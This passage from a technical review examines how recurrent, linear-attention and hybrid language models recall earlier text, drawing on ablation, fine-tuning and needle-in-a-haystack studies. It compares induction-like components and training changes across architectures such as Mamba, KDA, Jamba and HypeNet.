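*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) starts from behaviour, testing whether different models share a tendency to continue a sequence in its original order, whereas Bick and colleagues knew which heads to look for. The tests covered four Transformers with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama-3.1, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2) and three recurrent models (Mamba-130M, Falcon3-Mamba-7B and RecurrentGemma-9B). RecurrentGemma is a hybrid because some of its layers use attention over a window of recent tokens, and the test prompts were short enough to fit in that window.

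Bajaj and colleagues tested seven models on prompts that repeated one token, the anchor, 3 to 40 times among random tokens and ended with it. In C 3 F C 7 D C 2 B C, for example, the anchor is C, and a model that favours tokens that followed the anchor would give 3, 7 and 2 a higher probability than the other tokens. They averaged over 5,000 random prompts so that the identity of particular tokens wouldn't influence the result. All seven models favoured the tokens that had followed the anchor. Some preferred early occurrences and others late ones, but this difference didn't separate the Transformers from the recurrent models.

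A harder test used five episodes, with 200 random tokens between episodes. Each episode consisted of a context token, the anchor and a target, and the prompt ended with the context token and anchor of one episode. Since all five episodes shared the anchor, a model had to match both the context token and the anchor to find the right target. Most models gave the right target the highest probability, but Mamba and Falcon3-Mamba did so less reliably, especially for the last episode.

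For the ablations, Bajaj and colleagues ranked the Transformers' heads by how closely their attention followed the induction pattern. Disabling the top heads reduced serial recall more than disabling random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons. Recurrent layers have no attention heads, so the researchers ranked channels by how strongly each one influenced the probability of the correct token. The table shows how much serial recall fell when they removed the top channels or the same number of random ones. A negative number means recall rose.

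| Model | Top 1% | Random 1% | Top 5% | Random 5% | Top 10% | Random 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-130M | 68% | −92% | 98% | 6% | 94% | 58% |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 11% | 36% | 93% | 11% | 90% | 39% |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | −17% | 10% | 68% | 43% | 97% | 59% |

Removing the top 5% of channels did much more damage than removing a random 5% in both Mamba models. At 1%, the top channels mattered more than random ones only in Mamba-130M, and at 10%, even random removal did serious damage. The recall signal therefore seems concentrated in a small share of channels, though a larger share than the few heads that matter in a Transformer.

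The Transformer heads were selected for their attention pattern, so the drop in recall when they were ablated confirmed a prediction. But the channels were selected for their influence on the same probability that the ablation measured, so removing them would reduce recall whatever mechanism they were part of. Bajaj and colleagues therefore claim only that the channels function similarly to induction heads, not that the two correspond one to one.

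### Choices that the architecture leaves open

Similar ablation results show that two models both depend on a small number of components for recall, but not that those components carry out the same steps. Finding a binding stage and a retrieval stage in both architectures is also weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than it seems, because any model of either kind that recalls well will probably have something like these two stages. A model with a fixed-size state has to bind keys to values before the query arrives, and a Transformer that matches keys by content needs an earlier layer to do the binding.

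Features that neither architecture forces on a model are better evidence of whether Mamba models and Transformers converge on similar mechanisms. Falcon-Mamba shows signs of convergence. It condenses an answer option at its closing line break, as Llama does, although it could have used a later token. It does this in one layer and retrieves in the next, so in this case the bound information passes between layers. Mamba-130M differs from a Transformer in that it binds a pair of single tokens within one layer and one position later.

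This also helps to explain why Bick and colleagues' result differs from that of Arora, Rathi and colleagues, who had found direct retrieval in state-space models. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference to the use of small synthetic models. But Mamba-130M is a pretrained model, and its induction circuit would also count as direct retrieval, since nothing is bound before layer 17. The length of the recalled material may matter more than the kind of training. A short convolution can join two neighbouring tokens within a layer, but a longer answer option has to be collected through the recurrent state, and a later layer can then read the result. No one has tested both kinds of recall in the same pretrained Mamba.

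An interchange intervention could compare the architectures more directly. Researchers could take the vector at the line break after option B in one question and insert it at the same place in another question, where that option has a different letter. If Llama and Falcon-Mamba both then answered with the transplanted letter, the line break would carry the same information in both models, which disabling a head can't establish. The same intervention at the token after a key-value pair would show whether a bound pair ever leaves Mamba's layer 17 before the query arrives.

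## Recall in linear-attention language models: memory or training

Recurrent language models recall worse than Transformers of the same size, and researchers offer two main explanations. The state may be too small for what the model has to remember, or it may be large enough but ordinary training doesn't teach the model to use it. By the counting argument, memory must run out once a text is long enough, but it is unclear whether this already happens at a few thousand tokens, the length of most tests. If it does, training on recall tasks shouldn't help much, whereas if ordinary training is the problem, it should improve recall without any change to the state.

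### Where the loss gap lies

In *Zoology*, Arora and colleagues attributed 82% of the average gap between attention and gated convolutions to repeated bigrams (two-token sequences) that were rare in the training data. Among models with about 360 million parameters, Hyena had a perplexity of 3.83 on the tokens that complete such bigrams, and attention had 1.98. On all other tokens, Hyena had 10.75 and attention had 10.62. The share of the gap due to these bigrams was between 66% and 100% for H3, Hyena and RWKV, but 40% for a plain convolution without gates, which did worse on all kinds of token.

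Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated this analysis with newer recurrent models. They trained DeltaNet, GLA, Gated DeltaNet, KDA and softmax attention on 15 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Each model had about 340 million parameters, 20 layers and a context of 4,096 tokens. The table shows the loss on new text, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, in nats. The last four columns give the difference from softmax attention. A difference of 0.46 nats means the model gave the actual next token a probability about 37% lower than softmax attention did.

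| Tokens | Share of text | Softmax | DeltaNet | GLA | Gated DeltaNet | KDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a rare bigram seen 1–511 tokens earlier | 1.4% | 0.77 | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Completing a rare bigram seen at least 512 tokens earlier | 0.3% | 1.45 | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| All others | 98.3% | 2.39 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

With both distances combined, the gap on repeated rare bigrams was 0.12 to 0.22 nats. On the other tokens there was almost no gap, and KDA did slightly better than softmax attention.

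The gap per token is therefore still largest on tokens that require recall, but these tokens no longer account for most of the total gap. They make up 1.7% of this text, compared with 6.4% in *Zoology*. Lindqvist and Orvieto attribute the difference partly to the text collection and partly to the tokenizer. From the rounded losses, we estimate that repeated rare bigrams contribute at most about a third of the total gap for DeltaNet, GLA and Gated DeltaNet, while KDA has no total gap.

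The same numbers show how little ordinary training rewards recall. If DeltaNet matched softmax attention on every repeated rare bigram, its average loss would fall by about 0.003 nats, from roughly 2.4. But softmax attention learned to recall when trained on the same text with the same small reward, so the recurrent layers must also make recall harder to learn.

To find out which kind of recall is weak in recurrent models, Lindqvist and Orvieto measured loss on the second mention of rare tokens that occur twice in a text. If the same token precedes both mentions, it can serve as the key, as in the induction circuit. In these cases, at distances of 512 tokens or more, the recurrent models' loss was 0.52 to 0.85 nats higher than that of softmax attention. When a different token preceded the second mention, the difference was only 0.02 to 0.20 nats. Softmax attention is therefore better mainly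 at looking up an exact key far back in the text, and its advantage is much smaller in predicting that a word will recur without such a key.

### Prompts that repeat the words before the answer

Benchmark scores can hide this weakness. Lindqvist and Orvieto used six tests in which the model reads a document and then completes an answer. In SWDE and FDA, the model must extract particular facts from web pages and regulatory documents, and the other four tests are collections of questions. They ran each test with its original prompt and again with a prompt made of the four words just before the answer in the document. For a question about who played the Goblin King in the film *Labyrinth*, the new prompt was "Goblin King (played by".

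The table gives accuracy in percent, with the tests in order of text length.

| Test | Length in tokens | Softmax, original prompt | KDA, original prompt | Softmax, exact words | KDA, exact words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 306 | 28.4 | 34.8 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DROP | 309 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 67.7 | 57.1 |
| TriviaQA | 346 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 84.0 | 70.3 |
| SWDE | 1,302 | 53.7 | 29.4 | 65.8 | 36.7 |
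| Natural Questions | 1,832 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 48.9 | 18.8 |
| FDA | 2,271 | 50.5 | 12.6 | 69.5 | 14.3 |

To answer an original prompt, a model has to understand the question, find the passage that answers it, and retrieve the answer. Small models often fail at the first two steps, so better retrieval helps them little. Prompts that use the document's exact words remove those steps, because each token in the prompt matches a token in the document. With these prompts, both models improve on every test, but softmax attention improves more on most of them.

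The gap also grows with the length of the text. With the exact words, KDA was 10 to 14 points behind on texts of about 300 tokens and 29 to 55 points behind on the longer ones. Length seems to matter more than the type of task, because Natural Questions consists of questions, like the three short tests, but its gap is similar to that of the extraction tests.

A model may also know an answer from its training. To measure how much the models took from the document, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced the answer throughout the text with random words and counted how often the model gave the replacement. For example, "David Bowie" became "Syrup Check". On TriviaQA with the original prompt, softmax attention gave the replacement 16.4% of the time and KDA 14.4%. When the prompt asked for the exact words, the rates rose to 73.8% and 60.3%, and the gap grew from 2 points to 13.5. With the original prompt,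 both models still gave the true answer about 14% of the time, although the document no longer contained it.

Such prompts measure little besides verbatim lookup, and they are unrealistic because someone who already knew the four words before the answer would rarely need to ask. But the prompts do show that similar scores on ordinary questions aren't evidence of similar recall.

### Copying before and after fine-tuning

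A harder test is to give the model a passage twice in a row and measure how well it predicts the tokens of the second copy. Lindqvist and Orvieto supplied the correct previous tokens at every step, so even a model that retained nothing from the first copy could predict about half of the second copy's tokens from the preceding words in that copy.

| Model | Passage of 2,048 tokens | Passage of 4,096 tokens | 4,096 tokens, after fine-tuning on copying |
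|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.4% | 33% | 100% |
| DeltaNet | 56% | About 50% | 99.8% |

Before fine-tuning, DeltaNet gained a few points from having read the shorter passage and almost none from the longer one. Softmax attention copied the shorter passage well. It failed on the longer one for a different reason than DeltaNet, because the second copy lies entirely beyond its 4,096-token training window.

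Fine-tuning changed DeltaNet's weights but not the size of its state, and the model then copied 4,096 tokens almost perfectly, so lack of memory can't explain its earlier failure. A single layer of this size can hold about 3,700 random tokens when it is trained only to copy, and the language model has 20 layers. After further training on longer passages, DeltaNet copied 16,384 tokens with 98% accuracy and 32,768 tokens with 77%.

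Fine-tuning also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. On passages it hadn't seen before, its next-token accuracy fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. Copying may leave too little room in the state for everything else a language model has to track. But networks often lose one skill when they train only on another, so the drop may have nothing to do with memory. Separating these explanations requires training a model on recall and ordinary prediction together.

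### Repeated sentences and a reweighted loss

Lindqvist and Orvieto tried two gentler changes during the last 20% of training. The architecture and the number of training tokens stayed the same.

Sentence repetition copied short passages, averaging 64 tokens, to a later place in the same text until about 10% of the tokens were copies. This raised the share of repeated rare bigrams from 1.7% to 2.9%.

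The other change gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts better when it can use distant text. The model processes each text twice, once normally and once in windows of 512 tokens, with its memory reset at the start of each window. For a token y at position i, let p_full and p_short be the probabilities it gives to the token in the two runs. Then

$$\Delta_i=\ln\frac{p_{\text{full}}(y_i)}{p_{\text{short}}(y_i)},\qquad w_i=\begin{cases}\min(e^{\Delta_i},\,5)&\text{if }\Delta_i>1\\[2pt]1&\text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

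$$\mathcal L=-\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ln p_{\text{full}}(y_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

If the model gives a token a probability of 0.4 with the full text and 0.1 with the short window, the ratio is 4 and the token counts four times. If the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.1, the ratio of 2 is below the threshold of e ≈ 2.7, so the token counts once. Tokens in the first 128 positions of a window also count once, because even nearby context is missing there. An older version of this loss has no threshold and reweights almost every token. It improved recall about as much as the version with the threshold, but raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.087 nats instead of 0.033.

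The weights depend on what the model can already do. If it hasn't begun to use a distant cue, both runs give the token the same probability, and the token gets no extra weight. Sentence repetition doesn't have this problem because it creates new occasions for recall regardless of what the model has learned.

The table shows the results for KDA and softmax attention. The first three columns are accuracies in percent, and the last is the average perplexity on LAMBADA and on a set of Wikipedia articles.

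| Model and training | Extraction (SWDE, FDA) | Four question sets | All six, exact words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDA, standard | 21.0 | 30.2 | 43.6 | 27.8 |
| KDA, sentence repetition | 31.1 | 30.7 | 58.7 | 28.2 |
| KDA, reweighted loss | 29.5 | 35.2 | 51.7 | 29.2 |
| KDA, both | 39.1 | 35.1 | 66.1 | 29.7 |
| Softmax, standard | 52.1 | 29.3 | 68.3 | 30.7 |
| Softmax, both | 65.4 | 36.1 | 81.5 | 32.8 |

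Sentence repetition helped most with extraction and with the exact words, while the reweighted loss helped most with the original questions. Across the four recurrent models, using both changes added an average of 18.5 points on extraction and 5.2 on questions, and raised perplexity by an average of 2.0. Training KDA with both from the start raised its extraction accuracy to 48.9%, close to that of standard softmax attention, with about the same increase in perplexity.

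Perplexity rose about as much with softmax attention, which has no fixed-size state, as it did with KDA, so the increase doesn't seem to come from KDA's state being too full. Emphasizing recall seems to worsen ordinary prediction in both architectures.

Gains were much less even on needle-in-a-haystack tests, in which the model has to find a fact, such as a number, hidden in a long text. Averaged over four such tests and three text lengths, KDA got the complete answer right 37.2% of the time with the usual prompt. This rose to 39.3% when both changes came late in training and to 54.4% when they applied throughout. When the prompt gave the exact words before the answer, accuracy rose from 53.1% to 66.8% with the late changes and to 83.8% with the changes throughout.

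However, sentence repetition made some models worse. With 4,096 tokens of natural text, it raised KDA's score for finding a hidden number from 55% to 58% but lowered Gated DeltaNet's from 48% to 21%, DeltaNet's from 24% to 11%, and GLA's from 30% to 7%. KDA trained with both changes throughout scored 99% at about 2,000 tokens, 40% at 4,000 and 97% at 8,000. A full memory doesn't explain this pattern, because it should make 8,000 tokens harder than 4,000. When Lindqvist and Orvieto supplied the correct earlier tokens of the answer, the same model predicted 95% to 100% of the answer's tokens correctly at all three lengths. The model had stored the number but didn't reliably begin or continue the answer on its own.

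### Other training objectives

Earlier work had also blamed the training objective. In *Birdie*, Blouir, Smith and colleagues (2024) argue that a model can predict most next tokens from nearby text, and that it has even fewer occasions to copy because developers remove duplicated passages from training data. They therefore added other tasks to training. In one, the model receives the beginning and end of a passage, then the text containing it, and has to return the middle of the passage. In others, it has to reproduce a text exactly, restore the order of shuffled tokens, or fill in missing stretches. A reinforcement learning procedure adjusts the mixture of tasks during training.

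They also let part of the state read the prompt backwards, and trained forward-only versions to separate this from the effect of the exercises. In a test with 1 to 32 phone numbers to look up in 16,384 tokens, Hawk, a recurrent model, did significantly better with the new exercises than with ordinary training, whether or not it read backwards. The training objective therefore matters even without backward reading. A standard mixture of exercises from earlier work, in which the model fills in gaps and continues a given text, does not seem to be enough.

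The remaining gap to Transformers grew as the models had to retrieve more numbers. Blouir and colleagues say their training makes the decline in recall much less severe but doesn't remove it.

### Knowing the question in advance

A recurrent model needs far less memory to answer a short question about a long document if the question comes first. *Just read twice* (Arora, Timalsina et al., 2024) formalizes this with the problem of finding the elements that two lists share. A model has to remember all of the list it reads first, so it needs less memory if the shorter list comes first. In recall, the stored keys correspond to one list and the queries to the other. The paper proves that if the prompt appears p times, the number of bits in the model's state must be at least proportional to the length of the shorter list divided by p. This bound is very low for a single short question about a long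 document.

Arora and colleagues gave language models the document and question twice in a row, which raised average accuracy on six recall-heavy tests by 11.0 points across 16 models. They describe all 16 as recurrent, but their results list 14 recurrent models and two Transformers. The Transformers gained 8.6 and 10.0 points, and the recurrent models gained 11.3 on average. A Transformer keeps every token's keys and values on the first reading, so the repetition can't have helped it by saving memory. Saving memory probably explains only a small part of the recurrent models' gain.

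Their second method is stronger evidence. They built a linear attention model, JRT-RNN, that reads the first 1,024 tokens in both directions before it answers, so the question can influence how it stores the document. Its state is the same size as that of Based, the model they started from.

| Parameters | Based | JRT-RNN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360 million | 29.2% | 42.9% | 43.4% |
| 1.3 billion | 42.6% | 49.5% | 51.4% |

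The improvement at constant state size shows that Based used its memory poorly. But some of the improvement comes from repetition, because JRT-RNN received the text twice on three tests with short documents. The gap with the Transformer also reopened on longer documents. At 2,000 tokens, the larger JRT-RNN scored 55.2% on FDA and the Transformer scored 79.7%.

Knowing the question first isn't always enough, however. The retrieval failures in *Beyond State Capacity* occurred in two Mamba-2 models with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, more than 20 times the size of the models in Lindqvist and Orvieto's experiments. The prompt named a person before giving the phone book, but accuracy at finding that person's number still fell as the list grew. Adding the word "target" in front of the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long lists.

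The order of the layers explains this. A Mamba-2 layer sets its step size from the current token's vector alone, so it can write the right number strongly only if that vector already shows that the entry matches the question. With the word "target" next to the number, the researchers could read this information from the vectors after one or two layers. Without the word, it took nearly ten layers, and the step sizes reflected the information only several layers later. By then, some of the layers that matter most for retrieval had already processed the token without writing it strongly enough.

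Raising the step sizes at the ten digits of the right number brought accuracy close to 100%. The researchers suggest that ordinary training may be the cause, because it favours nearby text, but also that computing the gate from a single token's vector may be a basic limitation of the design. Their evidence shows that a full state isn't the only cause, but not which of these two explanations is right.

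### How much the size of the state still matters

*Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs* (2025) offers the best direct support for the memory explanation. Its method splits a long text into chunks and has the model answer from a single chunk, without further training. This improved large recurrent models on real and synthetic tasks and let some of them match or beat leading Transformers. The improvement probably means that the full text was overloading the state, but a chunk also contains fewer distractors and brings the answer closer to the question, which would help a model that had spare memory and hadn't learned to use it. Enlarging the state may also cause problems, as *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) links oversized states to an inability to forget.

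Some of Lindqvist and Orvieto's results also fit a memory limit. They tested how well a model with about 60 million parameters recalled passages from 512 tokens earlier. Sentence repetition raised accuracy from 18% to 45% near token 1,024, but only from 10% to 18% near token 4,080. The distance was the same, but the state covered about four times as much text at the later position. On two haystack tests with several hidden items, the recurrent models gave almost no correct answers, while softmax attention reached up to 99% on one and 62% on the other.

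Their claim to have closed the gap also depends on which softmax model is the baseline. After training with both changes, all four recurrent models had a lower loss on distant repeated bigrams than softmax attention with standard training. But softmax attention also improved with the same changes, and the recurrent models were still 0.22 to 0.34 nats behind it, down from 0.33 to 0.56. The two changes removed 29% to 40% of the gap, depending on the model.

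The rest may come from limited memory, from interference between similar keys, or from recall still being harder to learn in these architectures. The studies can't separate these causes, because none of them varies both the state size and the amount of recall practice in the same language model. Sieberling and colleagues quadrupled the state of Gated DeltaNet and gained 4.9 points on six recall-heavy tasks, while Lindqvist and Orvieto's training improved KDA by 9.3 points on their six tests with the original prompts and no extra state. The two experiments used different models, so the numbers are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that at about 350 million parameters and a few thousand tokens, practice helps at least as much as a much larger memory. Memory should matter more on longer texts, or when a model must retrieve many items at once, since practice can only improve how a model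 uses the state it has.

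## Hybrid models: which layers do the retrieving

Adding a few softmax-attention layers to a recurrent model can also improve its recall. Wen and colleagues proved that, in principle, a single attention layer after the recurrent layers is enough for lookup tasks. Only the attention layers need a cache that grows with the text, so a model with few of them saves memory. In *Jamba*, Lieber, Lenz and colleagues (2024) built a large hybrid with one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers. They put its cache at 4 GB for a text of 256,000 tokens, compared with 32 GB for Mixtral, a Transformer that uses about as many parameters per token.

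The table shows the layouts of five hybrids examined in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) and *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (Wang, Tse and Zhu, 2025).

| Hybrid | Recurrent layers | Attention layers | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecurrentGemma-2B | 18 | 8 | One attention layer after every two recurrent ones |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 26 | 12 | The same |
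| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 28 | 4 | One attention layer in each group of eight |
| Zamba2-1.2B | 37 | 6 | One attention layer for about six Mamba-2 layers |
| Hymba-1.5B | 32 | 32 | Both kinds side by side in every layer, with their outputs averaged |

Newer hybrids include Qwen 3.5, Nemotron 3 and Kimi Linear, which comes from the team behind KDA. Training such models from scratch is expensive, so other groups convert existing Transformers, keeping some attention layers and training recurrent layers to imitate the ones they replace. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied two converted families, HypeNet and Jet-Nemotron.

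### The Jamba experiments

Before settling on their design, Lieber and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 250 billion tokens. The pure Mamba and pure attention models predicted web text equally well, and the hybrids did slightly better than both. The hybrids did almost equally well with attention in one layer out of four or one out of eight.

However, pure Mamba did much worse on three benchmarks. In IMDB, the model classifies film reviews as positive or negative, and in the other two it answers questions about a text.

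| Benchmark | Pure Mamba | Pure attention | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 48.8 | 84.1 | 90.9 |
| QuAC | 20.2 | 27.9 | 26.6 |
| NarrativeQA | 27.7 | 45.8 | 43.7 |

On IMDB, Mamba often ignored the required labels and answered "Very Good" or "3/10", so part of its shortfall comes from not following the format of the examples in the prompt. Lieber and colleagues conjectured that Mamba struggles to learn from examples because it lacks the attention needed to form induction heads. They found 12 heads in the hybrid that, at the colon before the answer, put most of their attention weight on the labels of earlier examples, which also follow colons. This pattern fits an induction head, but they call the evidence anecdotal and didn't disable the heads to test it. Researchers have since found an induction circuit in layer 17 of Mamba-130M, so a model without attention can learn one from ordinary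 text.

They also found that Jamba worked about as well without position encodings as with them, which bears on the binding step. The small attention-only model of Arora, Rathi and colleagues had failed at recall without position information, presumably because its heads needed it to pick out the previous token. In Jamba, the Mamba layers before the first attention layer can supply this information. These layers may even do the binding themselves by writing the preceding token into the vector that the attention layer then matches.

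### Removing attention from three hybrids

Michalak and Abreu asked whether the recurrent layers of a hybrid could take over if its attention failed. They hid a sentence, about the best thing to do in San Francisco, in a collection of essays and asked the model to find it. The 100 prompts were up to 4,096 tokens long, with the sentence (the needle) at ten depths. An exact copy earned five points and a partial match fewer, and the score is the percentage of possible points earned.

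They removed attention heads in order of how widely each one spread its weights, which they measured by entropy:

$$H=-\sum_t a_t\log_2 a_t$$

Here, *a* is the weight on token *t*. A head that puts all its weight on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that divides it equally among eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In each attention layer, the researchers kept the *k* heads with the lowest entropy and set the output of the others to zero. In the main experiment, they did this only while the model was generating its answer.

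With no attention heads left, all three models scored 0%. Giving them the context and question twice, which had helped pure recurrent models in earlier work, didn't restore retrieval.

A few heads per layer were enough for retrieval, although the exact number is uncertain. Michalak and Abreu report near-perfect retrieval with five of Jamba's 32 heads per layer, or about 15%. But they describe a gradual decline that starts below 27 heads, and they place the final collapse at six heads in one passage and at four in another. RecurrentGemma-9B failed with two of its 16 heads per layer left, and RecurrentGemma-2B with one of ten.

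Jamba's benchmark results suggest that a score of zero reflects lost retrieval rather than a broken model. Ablation could break the whole model because every later layer then receives vectors unlike any it saw in training. But without attention, Jamba lost only 6.6 points on GLUE, a set of basic language-understanding tasks, compared with about 42 points on MMLU. The original Jamba scored 67.4% on MMLU, and losing 42 points from near that level would leave a model at chance. This fits Bick and colleagues' finding that MMLU depends on retrieving the right letter from the prompt. With five attention heads per layer, Jamba lost only about six points on MMLU, although it did slightly worse on GLUE than with none.

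### Hiding only the needle

In a more precise test, the researchers left RecurrentGemma-2B's attention heads in place but restricted which tokens the heads could read. They applied the restrictions separately while the model read the prompt and while it wrote the answer.

| Attention while reading | Attention while answering | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 50.3% |
| Normal | Needle only | 85.7% |
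| None | Normal | 68.8% |
| Normal | Everything except the needle | 3.7% |
| Everything except the needle | Everything except the needle | 0.0% |
| Normal | Needle only, with equal weights | 3.7% |

In the fifth row, attention covers all of the text except one sentence, so general damage is a less likely explanation for the zero. The recurrent layers still processed that sentence, but whatever they stored didn't let the model answer.

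In the third row, attention was off while the model read the prompt, so the attention layers added nothing to the prompt's vectors. When attention was turned back on for the answer, its keys and values contained only information from the rest of the network. To copy the needle token by token, a head has to find the token that follows the one just produced, so the keys probably contained information about preceding tokens. This suggests that in this hybrid the recurrent layers can bind each token to those before it, while attention does the retrieval.

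The last row fits the same explanation. The original weights peaked on the token the model had to produce next, and equal weights no longer mark that token. Michalak and Abreu acknowledge that their version of this test was crude.

The model also did better when it had access to only the needle than when it had access to everything, so the other tokens were interfering with retrieval. The experiments used only one needle sentence, so they don't show whether the division of labour holds when there are many facts to choose from.

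### Nine heads in Zamba2-7B

Bick and colleagues tested where the hybrid model Zamba2-7B carries out the second stage of the gather-and-aggregate mechanism, in which a head brings the letter of the correct option to the last token of the prompt. Zamba2-7B has six Mamba-2 layers for each attention layer, and its attention layers share two sets of weights. The researchers chose nine attention heads that mattered most for MMLU, seven in layer 47 and two in layer 59. In each head, they set only the last token's row of attention weights to zero. The head could still collect information at every earlier position, but it could no longer deliver any to the last token, where the model answers.

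MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while accuracy on knowledge tests stayed near 70%. Since guessing gives 25%, the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy above chance. The intact Mamba-2 layers didn't make up for the loss.

When Bick and colleagues completely disabled 60 attention heads in Zamba2-7B, its accuracy at extracting facts from web pages fell from 91.7% to 39.6%. Llamba-8B, which has no attention, scores 20.0% on the same test when intact. Some retrieval therefore survived in Zamba2-7B, in its other attention heads, its Mamba-2 layers or both. The experiment can't show which, because they disabled only attention heads in this model.

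They also ran the reverse experiment, adding attention to a recurrent model. They trained each layer of Llamba-8B separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama-3.1-8B, then put the layers together. The assembled model scored 64% on the knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, where Llama scored 67%. They then put Llama's original layers back, one at a time. Most swaps did nothing or made things worse, but layer 17 raised MMLU to 50%. Swapping in only one of that layer's heads gave 44%, and a second head accounted for the rest of the gain.

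This is strong evidence of where attention helps, but it doesn't show that a Mamba-2 layer can't do what attention does there. The regular Llamba-8B, which also has no attention, reaches 60.7% on MMLU. Its training included a step in which the layers adjusted to one another's errors, which the separately trained layers never went through.

### Function vectors

Wang, Tse and Zhu studied a related ability, inferring a task from examples. (They are not the Wang and colleagues who traced the induction circuit in Mamba-130M.) Suppose a prompt lists several countries with their capitals and ends with another country. A head's output at the last token, averaged over many such prompts, may encode the task "give the capital". This average is called a function vector.

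To find the heads that carry these vectors, they gave the models prompts with shuffled answers, which hide the task. They then used an interchange intervention, replacing one head's output with its average from correct prompts and measuring how much the score of the right answer rose. As a further check, they added the vectors from the best heads to prompts with no examples.

In both hybrids, Zamba2-1.2B and Hymba-1.5B, the most effective heads were mainly in the attention layers. Adding their vectors considerably improved performance on tasks such as matching countries and capitals, while adding vectors from the Mamba parts helped only a little. Hymba's Mamba part still contributed, since using attention alone had less effect than using both.

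Of the two pure recurrent models, function vectors worked in Mamba-1.4B but had little effect in Mamba-2. The Mamba-1.4B result shows that a recurrent layer can carry them when there is no attention layer. Wang and colleagues suggest that Mamba-2's many heads are each too small to represent a task.

The comparison also depends on how each layer is divided into heads. Hymba's Mamba part was counted as one head beside 25 attention heads, while each Mamba-2 layer in Zamba2 was split into 64. The model learns facts such as a country's capital in training, so these tasks test whether it recognizes the relation and involve less recall from the prompt than a needle test. Function vectors helped much less on tasks that required understanding a passage.

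### How reasoning training damages recall

Ablation identifies the layers that matter for retrieval by disabling them. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary training can also damage retrieval, and they could partly repair the damage. When they fine-tuned hybrid models on chain-of-thought solutions to mathematical problems, the models got better at mathematics but worse at finding specific information ("needles") in long texts, particularly in the harder versions of the test.

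The table shows accuracy in percent on the second and third of three needle tests. The repair restored the original query and key matrices from before fine-tuning in every softmax-attention layer and kept all other fine-tuned weights.

| Model | Test and length in tokens | Before fine-tuning | After | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypeNet-9B | Second, 256,000 | 67.2 | 9.4 | 19.6 |
| HypeNet-9B | Third, 256,000 | 52.0 | 22.8 | 42.6 |
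| HypeNet-5B | Third, 256,000 | 75.2 | 65.4 | 76.4 |
| HypeNet-2B | Third, 128,000 | 30.4 | 7.6 | 30.8 |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | Second, 256,000 | 22.2 | 11.6 | 7.6 |
| Jet-Nemotron-2B | Third, 256,000 | 40.6 | 27.8 | 34.0 |

The repair needs no further training, and the models kept most of what they had learned. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, HypeNet-9B scored 17.6% before fine-tuning, 39.8% after it, and 37.6% after the repair. Recall often recovered only partly, though, and in one case the repair made it worse.

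Zhou and colleagues restored the matrices separately in HypeNet-2B to test whether the damage affected which tokens the heads attend to (queries and keys) or what they take from those tokens (values). These needle tests used 128,000 tokens.

| Version of HypeNet-2B | Second test | Third test | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no repair | 48.4 | 7.6 | 34.4 |
| Queries and keys restored | 83.2 | 30.8 | 33.7 |
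| Only queries restored | 79.0 | 24.4 | 34.2 |
| Only keys restored | 71.6 | 13.2 | 34.2 |
| Only values restored | 36.6 | 15.2 | 32.1 |
| Queries and keys frozen during fine-tuning | 76.4 | 23.6 | 33.1 |

Restoring both queries and keys works best, as we would expect if they have to match each other. The average distance between each token and the tokens it attends to shows how the attention weights changed. In HypeNet-5B, layer 33 changed most, with 25 of its 32 heads now attending to tokens closer to the current one. This layer is an example, and the repair covers all the attention layers.

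Their explanation is that each step in a chain of thought depends mostly on the step before. They model the reasoning as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the current one, and state that the training signal *g* for attention between tokens at distance τ is limited by

$$g(\tau)\le C\,e^{-\tau/W}$$

where C and W are constants. With W = 100, the limit at a distance of 1,000 tokens is about 0.005% of its value at distance zero, so training would barely maintain long-range attention. But the proof has a gap. It limits the size of an average in which positive and negative signals can cancel, while the theorem is about the average size of the signals. Signals of +1 and −1 average to zero, but their average size is 1. Direct measurements in HypeNet-2B give better support, since the signal did fall roughly exponentially with distance.

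Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions instead of chains of thought raised HypeNet-9B's score on the third test at 256,000 tokens from 52.0% to 86.8%. Training on chains of thought doesn't always harm recall. After HypeNet-5B was trained on a second collection of them, its score on that test rose from 75.2% to 91.4%. The repair then lowered it to 79.4%, although the paper's text describes this as a recovery.

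Restoring a few matrices in the attention layers brought back much of the lost recall, while every recurrent layer kept its new weights. The remaining loss could come from the recurrent layers, which produce part of the input to the restored matrices. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this by restoring the recurrent layers' weights.

### Could the recurrent layers retrieve?

Michalak and Abreu conclude that only the attention layers in a hybrid learn to retrieve, and that the recurrent layers don't develop even the imprecise memory that pure recurrent models have. Their results support this for the models they tested. But an ablation only shows which layers retrieve after training, and the recurrent layers may fail at it only because they never had to do it. If attention learns to retrieve early in training, the model stops making the errors that could have trained the recurrent layers to retrieve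 too.

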